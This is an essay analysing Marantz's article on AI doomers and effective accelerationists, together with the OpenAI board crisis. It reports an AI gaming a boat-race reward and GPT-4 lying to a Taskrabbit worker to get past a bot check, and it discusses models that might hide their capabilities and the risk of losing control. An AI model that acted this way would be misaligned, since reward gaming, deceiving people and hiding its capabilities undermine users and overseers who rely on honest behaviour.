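# Andrew Marantz on AI doomers and effective accelerationists

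## The article and the two camps it describes

*Among the A.I. Doomsayers* (2024), by Andrew Marantz, is a long magazine article about two groups, mostly in or near San Francisco, who disagree about where artificial intelligence is heading. The first group thinks advanced AI may well kill everyone. The second regards that fear as mass hysteria and wants to build the technology as fast as possible. The New Yorker published the article online on 11 March 2024 and printed it in the 18 March issue as *O.K., Doomer*. It opens with a dinner in November 2023. That month, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days.

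Marantz is a staff writer at The New Yorker who reports on online subcultures. For his 2019 book *Antisocial*, he spent several years among far-right trolls and propagandists, and among the social media founders whose platforms carried their work. He reported the AI article in much the same way, by going to the dinners, and he presents most of the ideas through scenes in people's homes. Agustín Covarrubias (2024), who linked to the article on the Effective Altruism Forum the day it appeared, thought it balanced and even funny, but noted that Paul Crowley, one of the diners, had complained about its focus on people rather than ideas.

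The print title plays on "OK, boomer", a phrase young people use to dismiss their elders. The Economist had already paired "doomer" with "boomer" in 2023, and Marantz makes the same pun, using "boomer" to mean an AI optimist. The print and online versions have different subheadings. The online one divides people by what they expect, between those who think machine intelligence will change humanity for the better and those who fear it may destroy us. The print one divides them by what they want done, between those who want to build AI faster and those who want to "pull the plug". These divisions don't fully match, because plenty of people expect great things from AI and still want to go slowly.

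### Dinner at Katja Grace's

The dinner is at the West Berkeley apartment of Katja Grace, lead researcher at the nonprofit AI Impacts. Grace describes her job as "thinking about whether A.I. will destroy the world." The guests are Crowley, a cryptographer at Android; Michael Nielsen, an expert on quantum computing; Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute; and a former OpenAI researcher. They eat gyros made with plant-based beef and talk until midnight.

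Crowley says he knows Grace from "the scene", which Marantz describes as a few intertwined subcultures whose members argue at great length about matters most people have never considered, such as the welfare of shrimp. For about twenty years they have also argued about whether AI will elevate humanity or exterminate it. Marantz calls the pessimists safetyists, decelerationists or, "when they're feeling especially panicky", doomers. For most of the article, though, he uses "doomers" for the whole camp, from people who advise governments to people who treat AI safety as a set of hard maths problems. He says a few hundred people work on AI safety full time.

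Marantz gives their opponents a single paragraph at this stage. They call themselves effective accelerationists, or e/accs (pronounced "e-acks"), and expect AI to bring interstellar travel and the end of disease "as long as the worriers get out of the way." In parentheses, he adds a third group, the "normies", who he says live anywhere other than the Bay Area or the internet and have mostly tuned out the debate as science fiction or corporate hot air. This group includes nearly everyone on Earth, but he never returns to them as a group.

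People in the scene use two questions as small talk. "What are your timelines?" is about when AI will reach particular milestones, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can match a person at every kind of mental work. "What's your p(doom)?" is about the probability of catastrophe. Marantz defines p(doom) as the chance that AI annihilates everyone *if* it becomes smarter than people. Many people quote the number without the "if", which can change it considerably. Suppose someone thinks smarter-than-human AI has a 50 per cent chance of ever arriving and would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone if it did, and sees no danger from weaker systems. That person's p(doom) is 20 per cent on Marantz's definition and 10 per cent without the condition.

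Crowley's figure is "well above eighty per cent". Grace puts hers anywhere between ten and ninety per cent, and adds that even ten would be unacceptably high. Her ten-thousand-word blog post on whether to slow AI down concludes, according to Marantz, "I could go either way." This uncertainty makes her a slightly odd lead for an article about doomsayers.

Grace's former employer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, puts his p(doom) at ninety-nine per cent. Marantz introduces him by describing his fedora and "petulant demeanor". Yudkowsky is the best-known doomer, but he started out as something close to an accelerationist. He left school after eighth grade and in 2000 co-founded an institute to hasten the AI revolution. He then looked into whether AI might kill everyone, concluded that it might, and eventually renamed it the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

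Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking drew the readers who became the rationalists, a community that likes to argue from first principles and put numbers on risks. AI became their dominant topic around 2015. By then some of them were in touch with the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Over time the line between the two groups blurred. They came to share a worry about the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system's objectives match what people want. On this view, a machine with objectives slightly at odds with human flourishing would be dangerous even if it hated no one.

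Much of the rest of the article draws on Grace's own life. She grew up in rural Tasmania and visited San Francisco on holiday in 2008. At the airport she met a friend of a friend, who argued that AI was the most serious threat facing humanity. Her first reaction was "Hmm, not sure about that." She later lived in a group house in Santa Clara with the people who would form MIRI's inner circle, began and abandoned a philosophy doctorate, and in 2014 co-founded AI Impacts with Paul Christiano, then her boyfriend and later an alignment researcher at OpenAI. Marantz also reports that she bets on her own dating prospects in online prediction markets and is intermittently dating Scott Alexander, the most admired of the rationalist bloggers.

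Many people besides Grace appear in smaller roles. Marantz presents Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, as recent converts to the doomers' side. He only names the third, Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic about extinction. He also briefly quotes a few people who belong to neither camp: the economist Robin Hanson, who is broadly for AI and against slowing it down; the entrepreneur Gary Marcus, who doubts that AI will cause extinction but not that it could cause large disasters; and Timnit Gebru, a former Google computer scientist who thinks the same people promote predictions of both utopia and doom.

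The accelerationists return about three fifths of the way through the article, for roughly a sixth of its length. Marantz then goes to a screening of *Oppenheimer* at a co-living space where both camps meet, covers the OpenAI affair, and ends back among the doomers, first at Grace's again and then at a group house on the border of Berkeley and Oakland. In all, he describes four doomer dinners and one accelerationist party, in a smoke-filled San Francisco nightclub. The musician Grimes played at the party after telling the crowd that she disagreed with the sentiment of the event.

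### Guillaume Verdon and the beginnings of e/acc

The accelerationists' story starts with Benjamin Hampikian, a programmer and artist who in 2021 lived with his mother in Michigan's Upper Peninsula and spent part of nearly every day in Twitter Spaces, the platform's live audio rooms, where people riffed on future technologies. "We were just shitposting about a hopeful future," Hampikian told Marantz, at a time when everything else seemed depressing. The most forceful voice in the rooms belonged to a Canadian who posted as Based Beff Jezos. ("Based" is internet slang for boldly and unapologetically right; the rest is a spoonerism on the founder of Amazon.)

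Jezos posted lines such as "I am but a messenger for the thermodynamic God", which appeared above a picture of a muscular man in a futuristic toga. Marantz summarizes the underlying idea as a belief that the laws of physics and the "techno-capital machine" all point toward growth, so people should trust the system. The group eventually named this effective accelerationism, as a parody of effective altruism.

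The joke has more theory behind it than Marantz explains. The founders of effective accelerationism drew on the physicist Jeremy England's work on the origin of life. As they read it, the universe tends toward greater entropy, or disorder, living things speed this up by using energy, and a civilisation that spreads and grows speeds it up much more. They conclude that physics favours growth and that humanity's job is to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they command. The second half of the movement's name comes from an older accelerationism associated with the British philosopher Nick Land, who sees capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society and wants to intensify it. The article mentions neither England nor Land.

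In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a thirty-one-year-old physicist who had been a research scientist at Google. The magazine supported the identification with a voice analysis by forensic specialists at the University of Colorado Denver, and said that naming him was in the public interest. Marantz covers the revelation in one sentence, then turns to Verdon's motive. He quotes Verdon as saying that friends who work on powerful technologies get depressed because "the whole system tells them that they are bad". Verdon's remedy was "let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes." Verdon comes across as calmer under his own name than as Jezos, at least during a three-hour debate, but afterward he goes back to trolling his opponent. When Hampikian tweeted that the thermodynamic God was a dumb meme, Verdon blocked him. Hampikian still considers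 himself a co-founder of the movement but concedes that Verdon "owns the brand now".

Nadia Asparouhova, who writes about the culture of the technology industry, gives a separate and much friendlier account in *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, Winter 2024). It has the same outline as Marantz's, with pseudonyms, late-night audio rooms, Jezos at the center and Forbes at the end. Asparouhova says the conversations began earlier, in the first days of the Covid pandemic, but this doesn't contradict Marantz, who dates only Hampikian's part in them. Jezos introduced effective accelerationism publicly in a tweet in May 2022, and a newsletter that month carried four pseudonyms, including his. Another was Bayeslord, whom Asparouhova treats as a founder and Marantz doesn't mention.

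The accounts differ more on who was in the rooms. Marantz describes an artist at his mother's house, looking for some cheer. In The New Atlantis, many of the regulars are engineers at large technology companies who feel that their employers have lost all ambition, and who use pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. Jezos was one of them. He quit after three years, sold his car, moved back in with his parents and took out a personal loan to start a company, with $100,000 worth of graphics processors (the chips on which most AI runs) in his home.

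Marantz says Verdon spoke the line about heroes "early on". Asparouhova places what are plainly the same remarks in an audio discussion that took place after another in March 2023, so at least ten months after the launch and perhaps three years after the first conversations. The New Atlantis also prints the complaint that came just before them, about a "mind virus" in big technology firms that makes engineers hate themselves. In that context, Verdon is attacking the culture of employers like the one he had left. The line may also be a story he told about the movement once it had an audience, rather than the plan he began with.

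### The company missing from the article

Right after the line about heroes, Marantz cites Upton Sinclair's remark that people have trouble understanding what they are paid not to understand. He adds what he calls a more cynical corollary, that if your salary depends on a niche ideology that doesn't exist yet, you may have to invent it. He is clearly hinting at Verdon, but he never says what Verdon does for money. The only venture of Verdon's that the article mentions is a secret project with Hampikian and Grimes that "involves quantum stuff" and has so far produced one photograph.

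Verdon did have a company, Extropic, which designs chips for AI. *Extropic Intends to Accelerate AI through Thermodynamic Computing*, published by TechPowerUp, gives 2022 as the year he founded it. Extropic announced $14.1 million in seed funding in December 2023, three months before the article came out, and Forbes had already written about the company when it revealed his identity. Naming Extropic would have supported the hint, since a man who sells AI hardware gains when people build more AI. The audio rooms are older than the company, but the company and the movement's public launch both date from 2022, so the dates don't show which came first in his mind.

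Extropic is still in business in 2026, with Verdon as chief executive and headquarters in Waltham, Massachusetts. Its "thermodynamic sampling units" use the random electrical noise in transistors, which ordinary chips suppress, to draw samples from probability distributions. This sampling is a large part of what generative AI does, and Extropic's chips do it with far less energy. The company unveiled its first hardware in *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025). In September 2026 it followed with *Z1T*, a family of models resembling those behind today's chatbots, for its first production-scale chip, the Z1. It estimated that the chip was more than a hundred times as energy-efficient as graphics processors.

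On 29 July 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a letter of intent to give Extropic, Based Beff Jezos's company, up to $75 million for research and development. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* lists it as one of seven such letters to chip companies. The letter is non-binding, as Extropic (2026) acknowledged the same day, and the money depends on a final agreement and on the company meeting its milestones. In return, the department would take a minority stake in Extropic.

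## What the camps disagree about, and how much of it Marantz conveys

Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described both doomers and accelerationists as believing that AI is vastly powerful and will determine civilisation's fate. They disagree about four questions: how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, whether slowing down would hand power to an authoritarian state, whether it would be a loss if machines replaced us, and whether markets and trial and error would correct mistakes in time. People don't always agree with their own camp on all four.

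### Losing control

Crowley said briefly that we are building machines that might become much smarter than us, and that this seems dangerous. The fuller argument rests on the alignment problem. Developers train a system to pursue a measurable objective that is never quite what they want, and a more capable system finds more ways to exploit the difference.

Yudkowsky adds that we may get only one chance. In a passage quoted in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), he says that solving alignment would be a terrible challenge if we had a time limit but unlimited safe retries, or if we had unlimited time but had to succeed "on the first critical try". He thinks we face both constraints. Grace is much less certain, but her survey found that the median machine learning researcher gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. She asks how confident any responsible person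 can be that the work is safe, given those numbers.

Verdon answered the doomers at length in a 2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. He thinks they project human traits onto machines. People evolved to guard against threats and sometimes to strike first, he says, but current AI systems are "literally stateless machines". Like the amnesiac in *Memento*, they start up with some notes, do a bit of work and shut down. He also thinks the fear is self-fulfilling, because people who dwell on disasters end up exploring designs close to those disasters.

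The point about stateless machines is weaker than it sounds, because the doomers' argument doesn't need a survival instinct. Marantz gives a good example, a model that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. OpenAI rewarded it for points, assuming that it would try to finish the race, but it found a lagoon where it could circle forever and run up a high score while catching fire and hitting other boats. A badly specified reward led to this behavior without any survival instinct. Verdon also concedes that machines might start to protect themselves if they gained persistence, and elsewhere in the same interview he talks as if they are gaining it.

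*Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses recent failures in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. Mowshowitz, a critic of effective accelerationism, argues that modest prudence may not be enough. Failures in present systems make the worry more concrete, but we can't learn from them whether we could recover from a failure in a far stronger system.

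If a capable system repeatedly resisted correction without being prompted to, that would be strong evidence for the doomers. Good behaviour would reassure them less, because a model might be hiding what it can do, a possibility two of Grace's guests debate in the article. The doomers' position is therefore hard to refute, which is a fair complaint against it. A reliable way to read a model's aims from its internal workings would help both sides.

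### Slowing down and authoritarian power

Accelerationists fear that a slowdown would let China or another autocracy get ahead. Andreessen (2023) writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "Technologically weak liberal democracies lose to their autocratic rivals". They also fear its effects at home. Verdon told Marantz that if the doomers spread enough fear, people could end up under an authoritarian state that uses AI against them. By 2026 he was calling a large gap in AI power the greatest danger, since a company or country far ahead of the others could dominate them. He wants to spread the capability through open-source AI.

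Some of the doomers' own writing supports the domestic fear. Marantz cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2019 that keeping dangerous technology in check might take more preventive policing, or more global government, than the world has ever had. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for a ban on the largest AI computing centers, with airstrikes on rogue ones if necessary. This follows from his earlier argument that a few leading companies holding back would only gain time, unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide.

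Grace's essay takes on the foreign race directly, with a series of simple games. Two players each choose whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten from the other. It always pays to build, which makes this an arms race. Now suppose that everyone loses ten units if anyone builds. Then nobody should build, whatever the rival does, and Grace calls this a suicide race. In her middle case, building brings a 50 per cent chance of destruction, and your expected payoffs are:

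| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

Here you should do whatever your rival does. If both hold back, neither has a reason to start.

The same sums work for any probability of destruction, *p*. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, so it beats holding back when *p* is below 45 per cent. Against a rival who builds, you get −1 − 10*p* by building and −10 by holding back, so building is better up to 90 per cent. Grace stresses that the numbers are invented, and that extinction would be a far greater loss than ten times a research budget. If the loss were 1,000 units, the first threshold would fall below 1 per cent, but the second would stay at 90. The accelerationists' best point is therefore that, in this model, you have a reason to build if your rival is certain to build anyway, even if the loss from extinction is enormous.

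The first model's result depends on safety work making no difference, an assumption Grace drops in a second model. There, each side splits its effort between safety and speed, and half of your safety work also helps your rival. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and your rival spends everything on speed. You still do best by spending everything on safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than your own chance of winning. Grace concludes only that racing isn't obviously right.

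She also doubts that rivals always race. Countries with very different cultures have held back from human cloning without an explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a man who edited babies' genes. A harsher review in The New York Review of Books calls talk of a geopolitical contest a "convenient pretext" for unfettered AI development.

The more recent debate is about concentrated power in general. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), Verdon debates Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who wants to accelerate more carefully to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control. Verdon also warns against merging the state with AI laboratories. His own company makes chips and isn't a laboratory, but the Commerce Department's plan to take a stake in it shows how easily government and the AI industry form close ties, even without a slowdown.

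We would learn more from a real agreement than from these games. We don't yet know whether a rival government would match a slowdown it could verify, or whether inspectors could verify one by tracking chips, as some doomers propose, without watching everyone.

### Machine successors

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) say that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They expect that attachment to the human form will one day look like the belief that the sun goes round the Earth. They add that we wouldn't be here if every earlier species had been afraid of evolving into something else. They aren't worried that our successors would be unconscious "zombies", because they expect conscious minds to outcompete unconscious ones.

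Andreessen, the accelerationists' most prominent backer, lists both men among his patron saints, but on whether humans should stay in charge he is closer to the doomers than to Verdon. He writes that "All the machines work for us", calls people the ultimate resource, and wants 50 billion or more of them.

Doomers object to everyone dying, perhaps to be replaced by something that cares about nothing we value, but not necessarily to minds made of silicon. The young Yudkowsky looked forward to uploading human brains into computers. Hsu put a version of the doomers' objection to Verdon, saying that some people feel nothing could compensate for the end of humanity. Verdon replied that all genes and ideas compete to persist and that we should try to look at the contest from outside. He hopes for a symbiosis between people and machines, and says he wants to avoid unnecessary suffering on the way.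 He also says that suffering isn't an objective thing "from a physics standpoint", which leaves it unclear why he'd want to avoid it.

A contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the obvious objection that the universe may tend toward entropy without that being good. Leahy pressed Verdon on the same point in their February 2024 debate, asking whether someone who wants to maximize free energy should also want to set off a collapse of the vacuum, a hypothetical event that would destroy everything we know. Mowshowitz writes in *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* that Verdon briefly admitted that growth and free energy aren't his only ultimate values. Once he grants that, he can't use physics to decide whether human extinction would be acceptable.

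Research on machine consciousness could settle part of the dispute, because a universe of unconscious successors would be bad by most accelerationists' standards too, but no experiment could settle what we ought to value. Verdon said in 2026 that machine consciousness was only then getting close to being a serious debate.

### Markets and trial and error

A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, an earlier post about the movement, thought the camps differed mainly over whether to believe in "the inherently aligning behavior of markets". Jezos and bayeslord make their most careful argument on this point. They say that companies and states compete for resources, which under capitalism tend to flow to those that are useful to civilisation. They also argue that the whole system is too complex for anyone to predict. Regulators have to work with simple models and incomplete information,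 and their mistakes affect everyone below them. Jezos and bayeslord therefore expect many independent attempts to find good uses for a new technology sooner.

They support this with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. Regulation makes everyone behave more alike, so they think it slows adaptation. Andreessen reaches a similar conclusion from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that useful knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers. He adds that if AI could prevent deaths from disease and car crashes, any delay means more people die.

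Fisher's theorem doesn't support the accelerationists' argument. Fitness in biology means success at reproducing, and something can spread very well while harming everyone around it. Selection also works by letting failures die out while others carry on. That's fine for companies, but there is only one human civilisation, so if it makes a fatal mistake there are no others for selection to favour.

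Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), the recording of the debate with Leahy, includes an eight-minute discussion of leaded gasoline, which companies sold for decades until governments banned it. The example is useful to both camps because the market didn't correct the mistake by itself, but people survived long enough to correct it.

Much of the coordination Grace describes comes from the bottom up, through information, stigma and local laws, so she is less of a central planner than accelerationists imagine doomers to be. She points out that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. If AI is really likely to kill its makers, good information might be enough to stop most of them.

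Grace's examples of restraint also show that it can do harm. They include nuclear energy and strep A vaccines, which the United States banned from human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace uses these examples as evidence that societies can hold back a valuable technology, while Andreessen would use them as evidence that holding back is a disaster. He says the failure to build civilian nuclear power was perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. They agree that restraint is possible but disagree about whether AI is dangerous enough to justify the harm, which again depends on the odds of losing control.

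Verdon's criticism of Anthropic undermines his faith in markets. He told Hsu that the company was obsessed with building a "singleton", a single dominant AI, "even though that's not what the market wants". But private investors fund Anthropic, so if he is right about its goal, the market is funding what he fears most and can't be relied on to correct the mistake.

The record of failures will be the best evidence on this question. Trial and error looks better if serious problems first appear in small forms and companies fix them before building stronger systems, and worse if the same problems return in those systems. It is too early to tell which pattern OpenAI's evaluation failures fit.

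### What reaches the reader of the article

Marantz conveys the doomers' case on loss of control very well. Besides the boat race, he describes a test in which GPT-4 hired a worker through Taskrabbit to get past a check for bots, then pretended to have a vision impairment when the worker asked whether it was a robot. He also reports that Bengio, a leading scientist, used to think of human extinction from AI as something like an asteroid strike, with a tiny probability. When ChatGPT came out and Bengio saw how fast the models were improving, he started to wonder whether the chance was ten per cent. The accelerationists' answer is mostly Andreessen's "p(Doom) = 0" and his complaint about a "moral panic", and Marantz doesn't explain why Andreessen thinks the probability is zero.

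The argument about authoritarian rivals gets a few sentences, and the best line in its favour, about arming "the good guys before the bad guys", comes from Ben Goldhaber, who runs an AI safety group. Verdon's warning about authoritarian government gets one sentence. Marantz doesn't represent Grace's argument much better. He reduces her games to "several game-theory charts" and treats "I could go either way" as a comic anticlimax, although her next sentence begins "My tentative guess is yes". According to *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, slowing AI became a far more popular position in that community after her essay appeared.

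Marantz quotes both sides on machine successors. Verdon writes that consciousness will have to move to "non-biological substrates" to reach the stars, and Grace says it had never occurred to her side to add "And, also, we think that's a bad thing." The exchange is funny and shows a disagreement about values. But Marantz says Verdon wrote the line "recently", although Jezos and bayeslord published it in July 2022. They attributed the view to "parts of e/acc" and gave Verdon as the example. Marantz leaves out Andreessen's contrary view.

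Marantz almost entirely omits the case for markets. He quotes Verdon saying that the movement is "about having faith that the system will figure itself out", but gives no reason for that faith. He comes closest in the scene at the *Oppenheimer* screening, where he asks whether the history of the bomb is a story of overregulation, which stifled nuclear energy, or of a government that rushed ahead without thinking. The same dispute divides Grace from Andreessen. The scene then moves to Nielsen's talk about what scientists should do if they believe their work may be very destructive, but accelerationists don't accept that description of AI.

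The article is full of signs of a feud. Accelerationists put fast-forward emojis beside their names, and their opponents use pause or stop buttons. A diagram of a neural network at the "Keep AI Open" party has the words "COME AND TAKE IT" on it. Andreessen blocks the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for offering "respectful counter-arguments", but Marantz doesn't say what they were. He presents Hampikian's falling-out with Verdon as an excommunication. In covering Verdon's debate with Leahy, Marantz describes Verdon's composure and the videos Verdon posted two days later, edited to make Leahy look creepy. He leaves out everything they said about banning technologies, open-source weapons designs and regulation, though they spent thirty-six minutes on regulation and institutions alone.

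Marantz writes that from a distance the camps "can look like two offshoots of the same tribe", convinced that only AI is worth paying attention to. This fairly describes their social world but explains little about their disagreement, since two people can agree that a decision is very important and disagree completely about what to do.

One interpretation, which Marantz doesn't state and might reject, is that he treats the split as both a feud and a disagreement of substance, but explains the doomers' position through their reasons and the accelerationists' mostly through their motives. The clearest evidence is the Upton Sinclair passage, where he follows Verdon's account of his motives with a hint about his salary. Marantz also says that venture capitalists like accelerationism because they have an incentive to see the upside of new technology. This may well be true, but it doesn't show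 whether they're wrong. Marantz also examines the doomers' interests, including their tangled funding and the possibility that they live in a "delusional bubble", but by then the reader has already met their arguments.

The accelerationists brought some of this on themselves. Verdon admits that his announcement of the movement was partly a "shitpost", and even Asparouhova, in The New Atlantis, says that accelerationists can be juvenile and let their memes overshadow their substance. The investor Joe Lonsdale calls the movement a "cultural counterforce" when he introduces Verdon in the podcast episode *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. Verdon is also hard to summarize fairly. Mowshowitz found him reasonable for much of the debate, but says he kept switching between modest claims and much stronger ones. Mowshowitz also says that Verdon went online afterward and accused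 Leahy of calling for violence, over a remark about the state's role in keeping the peace.

Still, Marantz could have found the serious version of the accelerationist case. Asparouhova reports that Verdon and Bayeslord have repeatedly said they support work on aligning AI, and quotes Bayeslord calling it valuable "reliability engineering". The argument about markets had been public for twenty months, on the same page as the line about non-biological substrates that Marantz quotes.

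## How Marantz connects the divide to the OpenAI board crisis

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its board had a duty to put its mission of AGI that benefits all of humanity ahead of the company's success. On 16 November four of the six board members signed a document dismissing Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. The other two members were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Sutskever told Altman on a video call the next day. In OpenAI's (2023) announcement, the board said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

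The decision lasted only days. Thrive, a venture capital firm, was about to close a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell millions of dollars in shares. It put the deal on hold and suggested it would go ahead only if Altman came back. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 750 employees threatened to accept. The first to sign their letter was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board had made interim chief executive and then replaced. Sutskever signed too. Altman returned, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined.

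### Doomers against boomers

By Sunday 19 November, The Economist had published *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023), with the subheading "Doomers and boomers are fighting for AI dominance". It presented the firing as the most dramatic sign yet of a wider divide in Silicon Valley, but admitted that the board's reasons were unclear. The rumours it reported were about Altman's side projects and fears that he was expanding the business too fast to consider safety.

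The Economist also thought the camps had commercial interests. Doomers tended to be well-funded early leaders with proprietary models, who might gain from strict rules. Boomers were more often smaller firms trying to catch up, and they preferred open-source software. This may help explain the lobbying over regulation, but it doesn't explain Altman's firing. OpenAI was the early leader and kept its models proprietary, so by these criteria it was a doomer company, and so were its main rivals. The Economist said that OpenAI's structure straddled the divide and that Altman seemed to sympathise with both sides, so it would be odd for him to lose his job in a conflict between them.

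Accelerationists had no such doubts. Lichtenberg's Fortune article *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (2023) reported that Andreessen had posted "E/acc!" on the Saturday afternoon. Based Beff Jezos wrote "This was always their plan", accused effective altruists of infiltrating companies, and advised his followers to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". Lichtenberg used the same two camps to explain the crisis, but noted that nobody outside yet knew exactly why the board had acted. Fortune (2023) reported that Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, blamed the board members' "religion of 'effective altruism'".

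The theory had some basis. Toner had ties to effective altruism, and Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder of AI safety work, had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a board seat. But the people posting that weekend hadn't seen the evidence the board relied on.

### The paragraph in the 2024 article

Marantz gives the crisis a single paragraph, near the end of the article, to illustrate his remark that the doomers "have seemed to be losing ground". The first setback he describes came in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, the richest and most famous effective altruist, was exposed as a fraudster. The second was the attempt by a few "safety-conscious members" of OpenAI's board to "purge" Altman. Marantz writes that they may have had compelling reasons but could never explain them clearly, and that people saw the failed coup, "rightly or wrongly, as a blow to the doomer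 cause".

He then quotes, in parentheses, someone familiar with the board's thinking, who told him that the reason was "challenges with governing the C.E.O.", not an "immediate existential safety issue". If the source is right, the crisis wasn't a battle between the camps, or at least didn't start as one.

Marantz's claim about perception can still be true, since the affair could hurt the doomers' reputation whatever the board's motives were. But he puts the evidence against the factional story in an aside, in a paragraph that uses that story's vocabulary ("safety-conscious", "purge", "coup"). The next sentence is Scott Alexander's joke about how unpopular effective altruism has become. A reader could easily conclude that the doomers tried to seize OpenAI and failed. The source's word "immediate" also deserves more attention, because it does not rule out a longer-term worry about safety.

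He is also a little hard on the board. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes a second statement, from the Sunday, in which the directors said that Altman's behaviour and "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. After stepping down, Toner wrote that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". The explanation was clear enough, but without examples it persuaded almost nobody.

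### Complaints about honesty

Toner gave some examples in May 2024, in an interview on The TED AI Show. According to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), she rejected speculation that a technical advance had frightened the board. She said Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright. By her account, the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. Altman hadn't told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and he had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that after she co-wrote a paper comparing OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic, he lied to other directors to try to push her out.

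The ChatGPT example is the weakest of these. Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that OpenAI had released the chatbot as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Toner said that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for any one incident, and that the problem was the accumulation. Such a pattern is a reasonable basis for losing trust in someone, but it is very hard to explain in a press release.

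By then OpenAI had published a summary of an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to the summary, the firm found that the board's decision to remove Altman came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also thought the board's first public statement had accurately described its reasons. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but in haste and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

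Fortune (2024) reported these findings on 8 March, three days before Marantz's article went online. They match his anonymous source's account almost exactly, but he doesn't mention them. It may well have been too late to change a long magazine article, but the online version could have included a sentence about them.

Marantz returned to the firing two years later with Ronan Farrow, in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, which The New Yorker published in April 2026. They interviewed more than a hundred people with firsthand knowledge of how Altman does business, and found that WilmerHale's review was weaker evidence than it looked. The firm never wrote a report, and gave its findings orally to Taylor and Summers. Six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency, and it seems to have looked mainly for clear criminality. Taylor called it "thorough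 and independent". The review is still useful evidence about the board's motives, but much less useful for judging whether Altman had been honest.

Farrow and Marantz also read the memos that Sutskever had sent to his fellow board members as disappearing messages. They contained about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, with explanatory text. One memo begins with a list headed "Sam exhibits a consistent pattern of . . .", whose first item is "Lying". (Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) lists his document about Altman as 52 pages long. The New Yorker's figure may be larger because it includes material about Brockman.) A second collection of more than two hundred pages relates to Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic.

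Farrow and Marantz write that neither collection contains a single piece of conclusive evidence. Many of the alleged deceptions would be ordinary office politics if they had happened only once. For example, Altman purportedly offered the same job to two people and told contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream. Someone could object to this conduct without having any opinion about human extinction.

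Some of this came up in sworn testimony in May 2026, in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accusing the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Murati had supplied material for Sutskever's memos, and in a deposition shown at the trial she called her concerns "completely management related". As early as September 2022, she had listed complaints about constant panic and changing priorities. According to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), Toner said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

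KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the judge accepted the advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. But the suit was about what OpenAI owed to its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his board. The witnesses also weren't neutral. Murati and Sutskever both run their own AI companies, though Sutskever's OpenAI stake, worth about $7 billion, gave him a strong reason not to damage the company.

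### Where safety came in
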